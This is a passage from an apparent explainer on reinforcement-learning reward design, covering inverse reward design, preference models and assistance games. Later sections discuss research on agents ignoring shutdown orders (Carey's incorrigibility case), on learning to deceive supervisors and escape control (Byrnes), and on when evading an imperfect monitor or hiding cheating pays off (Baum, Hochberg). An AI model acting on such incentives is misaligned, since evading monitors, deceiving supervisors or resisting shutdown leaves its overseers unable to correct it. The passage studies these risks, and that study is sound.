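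The proof covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of confusion to be too strict for real learned rewards. They identify two warning signs: the agent can't collect the main reward often, and it can stay indefinitely in a promising but unrewarding state. Van Roy describes a possible remedy, which is to assume that people take the future into account when they choose, and to use those choices to learn the reward and the value separately.

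### How people write rewards

Most designers don't use any of this theory. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox presents a review of 19 papers on autonomous driving. The review examined 10 of their reward functions in detail. Its main test compares two trips. One car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and the other stays parked. Everyone should prefer the parked car. If a reward function gives +1 for each stretch of progress and −1 for a crash, a car that completes four stretches before crashing gets $4 - 1 = 3$, while the parked car gets 0. Of the nine reward functions that allowed this comparison, seven ranked the trip with the crash higher.

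A reward can pass this test and still encourage too much risk. Suppose a successful trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A car that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time averages $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$, so it scores higher than a parked car. The break-even point is one crash in six trips. Similar calculations on the published rewards produced the comparison with drunk teenage drivers. In one of those rewards, driving at 80 km/h earns 1 per time step and a collision subtracts 10, so ten steps at top speed cancel out a collision.

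Thirteen of the 19 papers used shaping, for instance to keep the car near the centre of its lane. The review examined eight of these in detail. None of the eight separated the hints from the true reward or used a recognised safe method, and only two acknowledged that they were shaping.

People usually design rewards by trial and error. They write a reward, train an agent, look at its behaviour and adjust the reward. All eight driving papers whose authors described their process used this method, as did 92% of 24 reinforcement-learning experts in a survey. In 2023, Serena Booth, Knox and others studied the risks using a test world from Singh, Lewis and Barto's paper. They found that a reward function could give the best results with one learning algorithm or setting but not with another. Trial and error can therefore fit the reward to the quirks of one learner. In the optimal-reward argument,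 this fit is an advantage, which is reasonable as long as the learner stays the same and somebody judges the learner by a separate standard. Driving papers that mix the hints with the task have no such standard in their reward.

Knox recommends writing a reward for outcomes first and adding any hints as a separate function. The designer can then plot the two totals side by side and notice if the agent collects more hints while doing worse at the task. It also helps if the total reward has a plain meaning. In a maze, a reward of −1 per step until the exit adds up to minus the time taken, and the designer wants to minimise that time. Giving 0 for each step in the right direction and −1 for any other works only if the designer knows the right directions, and it becomes wrong if somebody moves the exit.

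### Getting the reward right before training

Trial and error is also expensive, and dangerous if the agent controls a real car or an insulin pump. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, therefore try to produce a good reward function before any training run.

The method starts with a conversation between two language models, one playing a person with a stake in the task and the other a facilitator. For a pandemic, the conversation might lead to a reward based on the share of people in critical condition, the strictness of the lockdown and hospital capacity. The models write code to measure each of these and estimate its likely range. The program then draws random values from the ranges to create pairs of imaginary outcomes, such as few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown and more cases under a looser one.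 A person or a model picks the better outcome in each pair, and the program uses the choices to work out how much weight each measure should have. It selects pairs where its current estimates of the weights disagree about which outcome is better, because those choices are more informative.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this on simulations of pandemic policy, insulin treatment and motorway traffic, with two known "true" rewards for each. They used the method from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* to check how well each new reward ranked 500 simulated runs. A score of 1 means the new reward put the runs in the same order as the true reward, and 0 means the two orders were unrelated. The table shows the results for two of the six goals when a language model also made the choices between outcomes.

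| Goal and description given to the model | Model writes the reward directly | Reward from imagined outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin, minimise health risks; realistic description | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Insulin, minimise health risks; very detailed description | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Traffic, maximise average speed; realistic description | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, maximise average speed; very detailed description | 1.00 | 0.97 |

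The models wrote a good reward when the goal was a single quantity. They did badly on the insulin goal, even when the description came from another model that had been given the true reward's code. The weights are probably the difficulty, since a list of everything that matters doesn't determine how much of one health risk is worth accepting to reduce another. The scores also varied a lot between the three runs of each method, particularly for direct writing. The method based on imagined outcomes did better than direct writing in most settings, but worse on a traffic goal that combined speed with safe distances.

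No people took part in these tests. A doctor might find it hard to choose between two imagined patients whose results no real patient could have, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether human experts can make such choices reliably.

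## The case for treating the written reward as evidence

Even a carefully weighted reward covers only the outcomes its designer thought of. Suppose the coffee robot's designer tests the robot in a building with tiled and carpeted floors. She subtracts 1 for each square of tile the robot crosses and 2 for each square of carpet, because coffee stains carpet, and the robot behaves well. The company then moves it to a building where part of the floor is always wet. The reward has no term for wet floor, so crossing it subtracts nothing, and the robot takes it over dry tile.

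Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and others argue that the robot shouldn't take that 0 literally. The designer chose her numbers to get good behaviour on tile and carpet, so they are evidence about what she wants there but almost no evidence about what she wants on wet floors. On this view, the robot should treat the intended objective as unknown, use the written reward as evidence about it, and be careful where that evidence is weak. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into a method.

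### Working back from the reward to the objective

The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward the better it makes the robot behave in the training environment, judged by the true objective. Let $V_{r^*}(\hat r)$ be the average true return, in the training environment, of a robot that optimises the written reward $\hat r$. Then

$$P(\hat r \mid r^*) \propto e^{\beta V_{r^*}(\hat r)}$$

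The number $\beta$ expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. At $\beta = 0$ she picks one at random, and with a large $\beta$ she almost always picks one of the best. Bayes' rule then gives the *posterior*, the probability of each possible true reward given the one she wrote:

$$P(r^* \mid \hat r) \propto P(r^*)\, \frac{e^{\beta V_{r^*}(\hat r)}}{\sum_{\hat r'} e^{\beta V_{r^*}(\hat r')}}$$

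The sum runs over all the rewards she could have written. Without this sum, a candidate could become probable merely because it assigns high returns to everything.

In the training building, the robot can reach the desk by crossing four squares of tile or three of carpet. Suppose the designer considered only two rewards: the one she wrote, which sends the robot over the tile, and one with the two penalties swapped, which sends it over the carpet. Suppose also that $\beta = 1$ and that her true reward is one of three candidates. In the new building, a shortcut crosses two squares of tile and one of wet floor, and the long route crosses six squares of tile.

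| True reward (tile, carpet, wet floor) | Prior | Chance she writes this reward | Posterior | Short cut | Long way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet floor harmless (−1, −2, 0) | 60% | 0.88 | 85.4% | −2 | −6 |
| Wet floor dangerous (−1, −2, −20) | 10% | 0.88 | 14.2% | −22 | −6 |
| Carpet better than tile (−2, −1, 0) | 30% | 0.007 | 0.3% | −4 | −12 |

If wet floor is harmless, the tile route in training is worth −4 and the carpet route −6, so the chance that she writes this reward is $e^{-4}/(e^{-4}+e^{-6}) \approx 0.88$. The chance is the same if wet floor is dangerous, because the training building had no wet floor. Her reward therefore nearly rules out a preference for carpet, but the odds that wet floor is harmless rather than dangerous stay at six to one.

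A robot that maximises average reward under this posterior still takes the short cut, which averages −4.9 against −6.0 for the long way. Averaging over the candidates is the same as planning with a single average reward, so the spread between them has no effect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use a more cautious robot, which draws a sample of candidates from the posterior and picks the plan with the best worst case. Here that is the long way, with a worst case of −12 against −22 for the short cut.

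Worst cases are only meaningful if all the candidates share a reference point. Suppose we add 30 to both trips in the "wet floor dangerous" row. The long way still scores 16 more than the short cut in that row, but the returns are now 8 for the short cut and 24 for the long way. The worst cases become −4 for the short cut and −12 for the long way, so the cautious robot drives through the water. To prevent this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure each candidate's returns against a common baseline. Of the three baselines they tried, the robot's typical behaviour in training worked best.

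### The lava experiments

The experimenters tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland, where a simulated designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The experimenters counted the runs in which the robot touched lava.

In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava, but the written reward gave lava an arbitrary weight, since no weight would have changed the robot's behaviour in training. Another version had two sensors that always agreed about the terrain in training. On lava, one sensor indicated grass and the other indicated the target. A robot that took its reward literally could mistake the lava for its goal, while the cautious robot went to the target that both sensors recognised.

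The hardest version had no terrain labels. Instead, the robot received 50 measurements for each square, and their distribution depended on the terrain. The designer had forgotten that lava might exist. They wanted rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and fitted a reward function to 1,000 examples of each.

The cautious robot reliably avoided lava in the simple versions, and the results were similar when the designer fitted the reward directly to the measurements. All methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted each square into target, dirt or grass, because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as the target.

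Lava covered only 5% of squares, so the robot could usually find a familiar route and lost little by being cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the same robot would avoid good things it had never seen, such as a giant pot of gold, and they expect asking the designer to work better than avoidance alone. The method also needs something close to the true reward among its candidates, and it takes a lot of computation because each reward the designer could have written poses its own planning problem. A follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), lets the designer write a separate reward for each training environment and combines these rewards as independent pieces of evidence.

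*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) brings similar caution to language models. A model writes several answers to a prompt, and a learned reward model scores them. Instead of choosing the answer with the highest score $\hat r$, the method chooses the one with the highest

$$\hat r - \lambda \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ estimates how uncertain the score is and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, an answer that scores 7 with an uncertainty of 1 beats one that scores 8 with an uncertainty of 3. This borrows the caution from inverse reward design but not the reasoning about the designer, since $\alpha$ is high for answers unlike the model's usual ones, whatever the people who supplied the training data had in mind.

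### Inferring reward from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from what people do instead of from a reward they wrote. If office workers carrying coffee always walk around a rug, a program can infer that they think crossing it is bad. The same method can help interpret a written reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sometimes save computation by having the robot work out how it would behave in training under the written reward, pretend that an expert demonstrated this behaviour $\beta$ times, and infer the reward from those demonstrations.

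The central difficulty, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), is that any observed behaviour is optimal under many different rewards. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, one of these is always a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell proposed choosing a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This excludes the zero reward, but people's actual preferences aren't necessarily the ones that make their behaviour look best. Russell had already noted in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't determine the reward, according to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

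In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which changes to a reward don't affect behaviour. A designer can double every reward, add potential-based hints, or change the rewards for individual outcomes as long as each action keeps the same mean. When the coffee robot releases a cup at an occupied desk, +10 for a taken cup and −20 for a spill average 7, and so does +7 for either outcome. Both reward schemes lead to the same behaviour, so someone who watches an expert hand over coffee in this building can't tell whether the expert minds spills.

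This doesn't matter if the robot stays in the same building and only needs the best policy, because both rewards lead to it. But suppose it moves to a building where half of all handovers end in a spill. Releasing the cup is now worth −5 on average under one reward and 7 under the other. Other rewards that fit the old behaviour equally well can give any average in the new building. For example, a reward of −241.25 for a taken cup and +2,241.25 for a spill still averages 7 in the old building but averages 1,000 in the new one. Skalse and colleagues prove the general result that wherever the probabilities of the outcomes change, the learned reward can be arbitrary.

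The result depends on rewards that vary with the next state, so restricting rewards to the form $r(s,a)$ would avoid it. But a reward of that form couldn't express a dislike of spills that carries over to the new building. A better remedy is to observe people in several environments with different risks, which narrows the set of rewards that fit. The wet floor was a problem for inverse reward design because one training building provides evidence only about the choices that come up there.

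### Preferences and mistakes

People also make mistakes, so a program that learns from them has to infer both what they want and how well they pursue it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone can't separate the two. The paper describes a person as a reward $R$ plus a *planner* $p$, which turns the reward into a policy $p(R)$. Some planner connects any observed policy to any reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce that policy.

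The usual response is to prefer the simplest explanation, which here means the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Suppose a man buys coffee every afternoon and then sleeps badly. A sensible explanation is that he wants both coffee and sleep but gives too much weight to the next hour. His behaviour also fits these explanations:

- He wants nothing and buys coffee by reflex.
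- He wants exactly what he does at every moment and never looks ahead.
- He wants the opposite of what he does and always picks the worst option.

These explanations are absurd, but each needs only a description of his behaviour and a few extra lines of code. No explanation can be much shorter, because all of them have to reproduce the behaviour. The sensible one also has to describe his particular biases, so Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be longer. Simplicity can't even settle whether he likes coffee, because reversing both the reward and the planner gives the same behaviour and hardly lengthens the program.

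Part of the argument is informal, since a program's length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language that makes the sensible explanation short. Still, it is hard to avoid the conclusion that a program that infers rewards needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that it can't get them from observation. People seem to share many such assumptions, because they often agree about who is being irrational. Inverse reward design also relies on an assumption, that designers usually write rewards that work in the environment they have in mind. This is reasonable for a designer who has tested her reward there, and the method doesn't extend the assumption to environments she never considered.

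*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) proposes a Bayesian framework for verifying and refining the objectives of language models. Inferring a model's objective from its behaviour is ambiguous in the same way, since a model can also pursue an objective badly.

### What a choice reveals

When people compare clips of behaviour, the standard method assumes that they go by the rewards within each clip, whose sum is the *partial return*. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge the decisions instead. They measure a clip's *regret*, the amount by which its actions fall short of the best ones:

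$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big[V_*(s_t) - Q_*(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

Here $V_*$ is the optimal value, as before, and $Q_*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards.

The difference matters most when the same action can earn different rewards. Suppose a safe action always earns 0, and a risky one earns +11 or −10 with equal probability. The risky action is better by 0.5 on average. If the prize were 9 instead of 11, the safe action would be better by 0.5. Someone who always prefers the clip with the higher partial return ranks a win above the safe action and the safe action above a loss in both cases, so no number of her choices will reveal which action is better. Someone who judges by regret prefers both risky clips, even the losing one, to the safe clip when the prize is 11, and prefers the safe clip to both when the prize is 9.

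Comparing the partial returns of clips of the same length also can't determine whether a constant has been added to the reward at every step. In a maze, changing the reward per step from −1 to +1 makes it best never to leave, but the difference in partial return between any two such clips stays the same.

To find out which model better fits human choices, Knox and colleagues taught people to drive a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid, with +50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep. They explained the rewards as sums of money and then asked which of two short clips was better. Removing people who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 choices from 50 people. They scored each model by its prediction loss, where lower is better. Random guessing scores 0.69, while partial return scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57. With enough data, both models produced rewards that led to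 nearly optimal driving, but regret did so more often with small datasets.

The regret model assumes that people know which actions are best. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) shows how using it can lead a program to infer the wrong goal when they don't. Suppose a person wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right and wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right. She therefore prefers clips where it moves left. A program that has the correct map and treats her preferences as judgments of regret will infer that she wants something on the left.

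Van Roy's suggestion to learn reward and value separately, so that they aren't confused, also helps here. Marklund and Van Roy score a clip as $\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$, where $V$ is what the person *expects* to follow and can be wrong. The program can then attribute her choice to a false belief about the left edge instead of a desire to be there. In a test on a five-by-five grid, two simulated people shared a goal but disagreed about whether the robot could pass through walls. The method recovered the same reward from both, although it needed about 15,000 comparisons of very short clips to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same place, because the expected future then cancels out. The simulated people chose exactly as the model assumes, so the test doesn't show that real people do.

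*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that the predominant method of fine-tuning language models on human preferences can be derived from either partial return or regret. The same training can therefore be interpreted in two ways, depending on the assumption chosen. Under partial return, people's choices reveal how good an answer is in itself, while under regret they reveal how good a decision it was to give that answer.

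### Robots that defer, and robots that stop

An *assistance game* keeps the person involved, whereas a designer who writes a reward and leaves can't answer questions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game in which a person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the parameters $\theta$ that determine that reward. The robot therefore benefits from learning what she wants, and she benefits from teaching it, so nobody has to add learning or teaching as a separate goal.

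Uncertainty can also give the robot a reason to accept being switched off. Suppose it thinks a planned action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and that switching off is worth 0. Acting without permission is worth −2 on average. If the robot instead proposes the action to a person who knows the action's value and switches the robot off when the action is bad, the average is $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the robot as interpreting a shutdown as evidence that being off is better.

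This reason disappears when the robot is confident enough and the person sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose, in the same calculation, that the person gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. Asking still averages $0.6 \times 0.8 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 0.2 \times 20 = 3.2$, so the uncertain robot should ask. But a robot that is 95% sure the action is good expects 8.5 from going ahead and only 7.4 from asking, so it will ignore the person. That is the right decision by the person's own standard if the robot's confidence is justified, but dangerous if it is misplaced.

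Carey (2017) constructs such a case in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. One action is safely worth 1. Another is worth 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on a parameter that only the person knows. With probability 0.1, a programming mistake has flipped a sign, so the robot calculates +54 where the true value is −50. The faulty robot then takes this action whatever the person recommends, and ignores an order to shut down, because nothing it could learn about the parameter would change its choice. The mistake leads to the −50 outcome in 5% of cases, which lowers the average reward by 2.5, more than the robot can earn in any of the other cases.

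Defenders can reply that the robot should have been uncertain about the sign as well. Carey answers that a robot would need to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is intractable. Too much uncertainty can also make a system underperform, as *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out. Hard-coding obedience to the shutdown order raises the average in Carey's example to 0.9, but only if the robot can't avoid the place where the order takes effect. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also abandons the single reward and proposes several in strict order of priority, so that the agent considers safety before the task.

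Sometimes the fault lies in how the robot interprets people. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a person and a robot who take turns building one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, placing a block at the side is the only good move for the shape she wants, while the other shape needs a block at the side and one on top, in either order. A robot that assumes she is simply building expects a side block with probability 1 if she wants the first shape and ½ if she wants the other. If it starts with probability $b$ on her actual goal, then after seeing a side block it reaches

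$$\frac{b}{b + \frac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

With $b = 0.2$ this is only a third, so the robot completes the wrong shape. Placing her block on top wouldn't help either, because the robot would then add the one at the side. Whenever $b$ is below a third, she can't prevent this.

The problem disappears if the robot assumes that she chooses her moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the other shape would have made that clear by putting her block on top, so a block at the side identifies her goal. Lazarski and Fisac prove that this works in one step for a class of problems where each goal can have its own signal, and they confirm it in the block-building task. Critics object that people may not be signalling, but Lazarski and Fisac reply that the robot still becomes more responsive to what people do, and so easier to correct.

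All of this assumes that there is a fixed $\theta$ to find. With several people there may be more than one, and Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that each person may then have a reason to mislead the robot. Even a single person may not know her own $\theta$. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) call this *specification uncertainty*, in which the designer doesn't yet know which reward expresses her preferences but could work it out given enough time. If so, the robot can handle her uncertainty like any other uncertainty. But if she has no view on how many late coffees are as bad as one spill, more time won't reveal one, and the robot may treat whatever she says when pressed as evidence of a preference she already had.

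Changing preferences cause a different problem. After 200 mornings of coffee, a robot that assumes a fixed $\theta$ will treat a request for tea as a mistake. The designer can let $\theta$ drift in the robot's model, so that old evidence gradually counts for less and the robot never becomes certain. The robot then has to decide whether the person has changed her mind or made a mistake, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it can't tell from her behaviour alone.

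## The case that reward shapes an agent without becoming its goal

The methods described so far assume that an agent trained on a reward will try to get that reward, or will at least reason about what it means. In 2022 the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that reward changes an agent during training, but the agent need not want the reward or even represent it. A robot trained with +10 for each delivered cup might end up trying to deliver cups, empty its gripper or reach people's desks, and the designer can't tell which from the reward function alone.

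A "goal" here is whatever an agent's behaviour reliably steers towards when circumstances change. The word implies nothing about feelings.

### What reward does during training

Turner's argument is mainly about *policy-gradient* methods, a family of algorithms that developers also use to train language models. In the simplest version, the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, collects a return $G$, and the training program then changes the policy's adjustable numbers $\theta$, its parameters:

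$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The gradient is the direction in parameter space that makes the action just taken more probable in that state. The return determines how far to move in that direction, and a negative return reverses the direction. The step size $\alpha$ scales every update.

Suppose the coffee robot has two actions at an occupied desk, "release" and "keep". Its policy stores a score for each and converts them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total. The scores start equal, so the robot releases the cup half the time. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a clean handover worth +10 raises the score for releasing the cup by 0.5 and lowers the score for keeping it by 0.5, which raises the probability of releasing to 73%. A spill worth −20 would have lowered that probability to 12%, and a reward of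 0 would have left it at 50%.

The reward is a multiplier in this update, not an input to the policy. The robot's network receives camera images and outputs probabilities. If the company disconnects the sensor after training, the robot will keep delivering coffee exactly as before.

Turner therefore objects to reading a reward function as a statement of how good each outcome is. It is more like a schedule of reinforcement, whose effect depends on what the agent was computing just before the reward arrived. If the robot was recognising a person and reaching towards a hand, the update strengthens those computations, and it strengthens a pursuit of reward only if the robot was already computing something like that.

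Take again the robot that can press its own sensor for 10 instead of releasing the cup for an average of 7. If $p$ is the probability that it presses, the update changes the score for pressing by an average of

$$\alpha\, p\,(1-p)\,(10 - 7)$$

This is positive for any $p$ between 0 and 1, so training always favours pressing. But the average change is 0.075 at $p = 0.5$, and 250,000 times smaller when $p$ is one in a million. Theorems guaranteeing that an agent eventually learns the best policy typically assume that it keeps trying every action. Turner points out that no real agent does this, since some actions would destroy it. A capable robot that already steers towards deliveries would also have a reason to leave the sensor alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press more and deliver less.

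Training selects for high reward, so an obvious objection is that it should produce agents that aim at high reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. For example, evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced animals that want food and company.

The argument has limits that Turner partly concedes. It doesn't cover an idealised agent that plans by searching for the actions with the most predicted reward. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern goes further and holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. By 2025 Turner had also dropped the supporting argument that an agent early in training knows nothing about reward and so can't have thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. Language models have read about reward, graders and misbehaving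 AI before their reinforcement learning begins, so $p$ may be nowhere near one in a million.

### One record of rewards, several goals

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, dodges monsters and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on thousands of varied levels that all had the coin at the far right. Two reward functions fit these levels equally well, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the far right.

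| Outcome | "Reach the coin" | "Reach the right-hand end" |
|---|---|---|
| Training level, agent reaches the end and the coin | 10 | 10 |
| Training level, agent dies on the way | 0 | 0 |
| New level with the coin halfway, agent gets the coin and stops | 10 | 0 |
| New level with the coin halfway, agent runs past it to the end | 0 | 10 |

Only the first two rows occur in training, so a program using the second reward function would make exactly the same updates as one using the first. With the same random numbers, it would produce the same agent. Whether that agent goes for coins or goes right depends on which is easier for the network to learn.

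When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the intended objective. The designer had specified the reward correctly, since the agent earned it only by collecting coins.

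*CoinRun* (2023) repeats the experiment and shows how misleading a success rate can be. With the coin moved, the trained agent still got it in 59.13% of levels, but a program that made random moves to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in its path. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also tested which wrong goal the agent had learned. The coin had always been next to a wall, so the agent might have been heading for the wall. They made the wall passable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent went through and kept going right. Their training method uses a *critic*, a network that learns to predict future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference, so the critic had not learned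 that the reward came from the coin either.

Agents in other games also learned to pursue substitutes for what had been rewarded. Agents trained to reach a yellow line in a maze later chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. Agents rewarded only for opening chests, in mazes where keys were scarce, went on to collect every key in mazes where half the keys were useless. Keys had been a means to the reward, and the agents had found keys more often than they had opened chests, so keys were easier to learn from.

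To distinguish a wrong goal from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a run $\tau$. One says that the agent was pursuing some reward $R$, and the other that it was following a fixed rule without any goal. The probability of the run under the first explanation is an average over possible rewards:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\, \eta(R)$$

Here $\eta(R)$ is the prior probability of each reward $R$. A similar sum over fixed rules gives the other probability. In a small grid world, the method gave a 99.99% probability of goal pursuit to an agent that walked efficiently to the place where the target used to be. It gave 7% to an agent that had memorised one path and got stuck. The calculation is impractical for anything much larger.

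More varied training made agents far more likely to pursue the coin, even when only 2% of levels had randomly placed coins. So few random coins make little difference to the reward. An agent that ignored coins but ran into half of the misplaced ones by accident would average 9.9 per level in such training, against 10 for one that sought them. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to learn to find coins anywhere. In the maze experiments, though, agents kept relying on location until the region where the goal could appear was quite large.

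These experiments show that a correct reward doesn't guarantee the intended goal. They provide little evidence on whether reward itself can become the goal, because a network that maps images of a video game level to moves such as jumping has no concept of reward to pursue.

### Rewards that see only behaviour

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, agrees that an agent's desires can differ from what its reward function rewards. In *Reward Function Design*, he gives the example of people who avoid an addictive drug. The brain's reward system would rate taking it as good, but these people have learned to judge it a bad idea, and they act on that judgment. Some people addicted to opioids even change their own reward function by taking naltrexone, a medicine that blocks the drugs' effect.

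Byrnes still thinks the form of the reward matters a great deal, because continued training "sculpts" the agent's desires to fit it ever more closely. With too little sculpting, the agent keeps whatever it picked up first, like the habit of going right, while too much makes it exploit every error in the reward. Byrnes considers stopping training early too crude a remedy.

Almost all reward functions in the field are what Byrnes calls *behaviourist*, meaning that they depend only on outward actions and the state of the world, not on what goes on inside the agent. Suppose the coffee robot reports its own spills. Admitting a spill earns −20, a denial that the supervisor sees through earns −50, and a denial that she believes earns +10, the same as a clean handover. If she saw through every denial, the rewards would fit "do not lie" and "do not get caught lying" equally well, just as the coin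 levels fit two goals. Once some denials succeed, the second description fits better. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes argues that advanced agents will learn not to get caught lying, and that the habit will generalise to pretending to cooperate while looking for a chance to escape control.

A few successful lies are not enough to make lying more rewarding than confessing. If the supervisor catches 90% of denials at random, a denial earns an average of $0.9 \times (-50) + 0.1 \times 10 = -44$. The argument holds only if the robot can tell which denials will succeed. If it learns that the supervisor never checks on Fridays, then denying on Fridays earns 10 every time. It is reasonable to fear this from a capable agent, though Byrnes admits that the argument is "not airtight", since training often fails to find the most rewarding strategy. Byrnes responds to the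 suggestion that developers should catch and punish sneaky behaviour by saying that nobody can catch all of it, and that the agent can learn about rules only by sometimes breaking them.

People mostly don't behave like this, and Byrnes attributes the difference to reward signals that depend on thoughts. A person can feel ashamed of a lie that nobody will ever discover, or proud just from imagining a friend's approval. Byrnes calls the mechanism *generalisation upstream of the reward*. If seeing a spider is unpleasant but knowing that one is nearby is not, an animal will soon learn to close its eyes. But if the reward system generalises from the sight of a spider to the belief that one is nearby, closing its eyes doesn't help. Byrnes also wants agents to have desires that are not purely *consequentialist*, meaning not only about how the world ends up. For example, the desire that humans stay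 in control concerns the whole course of events, so an agent that seized power and later handed it back would violate it.

This argument leads to a proposal for a research field of reward function design, whose central task would be to work out which reward functions, if any, lead to capable agents that are not ruthless. Human social instincts serve as evidence that such functions exist, though Byrnes doesn't claim to have one. Readers of the essay on behaviourist rewards objected that a reward based on an agent's thoughts will also sometimes be wrong. An agent that had learned to "follow rules unless you can get away with it" could then get away with breaking them by having thoughts that look innocent.

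### Why training might favour agents that pursue the score

Moving a few coins taught agents to stop going right, because going right no longer reliably earned reward. New levels can't train away the goal of scoring well in the same way. An agent with that goal succeeds wherever it correctly predicts the scoring, so more varied training tasks give it more practice without penalizing it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* and expect the problem to grow as developers do more reinforcement learning on models that know more about their situation. Their argument is the best answer to Turner's point about selection. Training selects for everything that correlates with reward, but most of those correlations break when the tasks change.

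Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, applies an incentive analysis to agents that earn reward for completing a mission and lose some when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. Let $q_0$ be the chance of success within the rules, $q_1$ the chance when breaking them, $M$ the reward for success, $d$ the chance of detection and $L$ the penalty. Breaking the rules earns more on average when

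$$(q_1 - q_0)\,M > d\,L$$

Take a task worth 10 that succeeds half the time within the rules and 90% of the time otherwise. (The numbers are invented.)

| Penalty | Chance of detection | Average reward within the rules | Average reward for breaking them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 5 | 7 |
| 30 | 20% | 5 | 3 |
| 30 | 10% | 5 | 6 |

Tripling the penalty fixes the problem in the second row. In the third, the agent has become better at avoiding the monitor, so breaking the rules again earns more reward than following them. Baum concludes that more training can make an agent less safe in this setup. The robots in inverse reward design treat a written reward as evidence of what their developers intended. This agent has no incentive to treat a safety rule that way, and the rule is just an obstacle to it. Separate training in good conduct may not help if the agent can tell it apart from training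 on tasks, because the agent can learn to respect the rules only during the conduct training.

The analysis assumes that breaking rules raises the chance of success, that the monitor misses some violations, and that the agent tries violations often enough for training to strengthen them. The last assumption plays the same role as $p$ in the example of the robot and its sensor. The analysis does not assume that the agent thinks about reward. The policy-gradient update strengthens whatever behaviour earns more reward on average, so an agent could learn a habit of undetected violations in the same way that the CoinRun agent learned to go right.

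Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, adds the choice between cheating openly and hiding it. Cheating earns $v$ and costs $k$ in effort, hiding it costs a further $c$, and a detected cheat forfeits its reward with probability $p$. If $d_0$ and $d_K$ are the chances of detection for open and hidden cheating, the payoffs are

$$u_0 = v(1 - p\,d_0) - k \qquad\qquad u_K = v(1 - p\,d_K) - c - k$$

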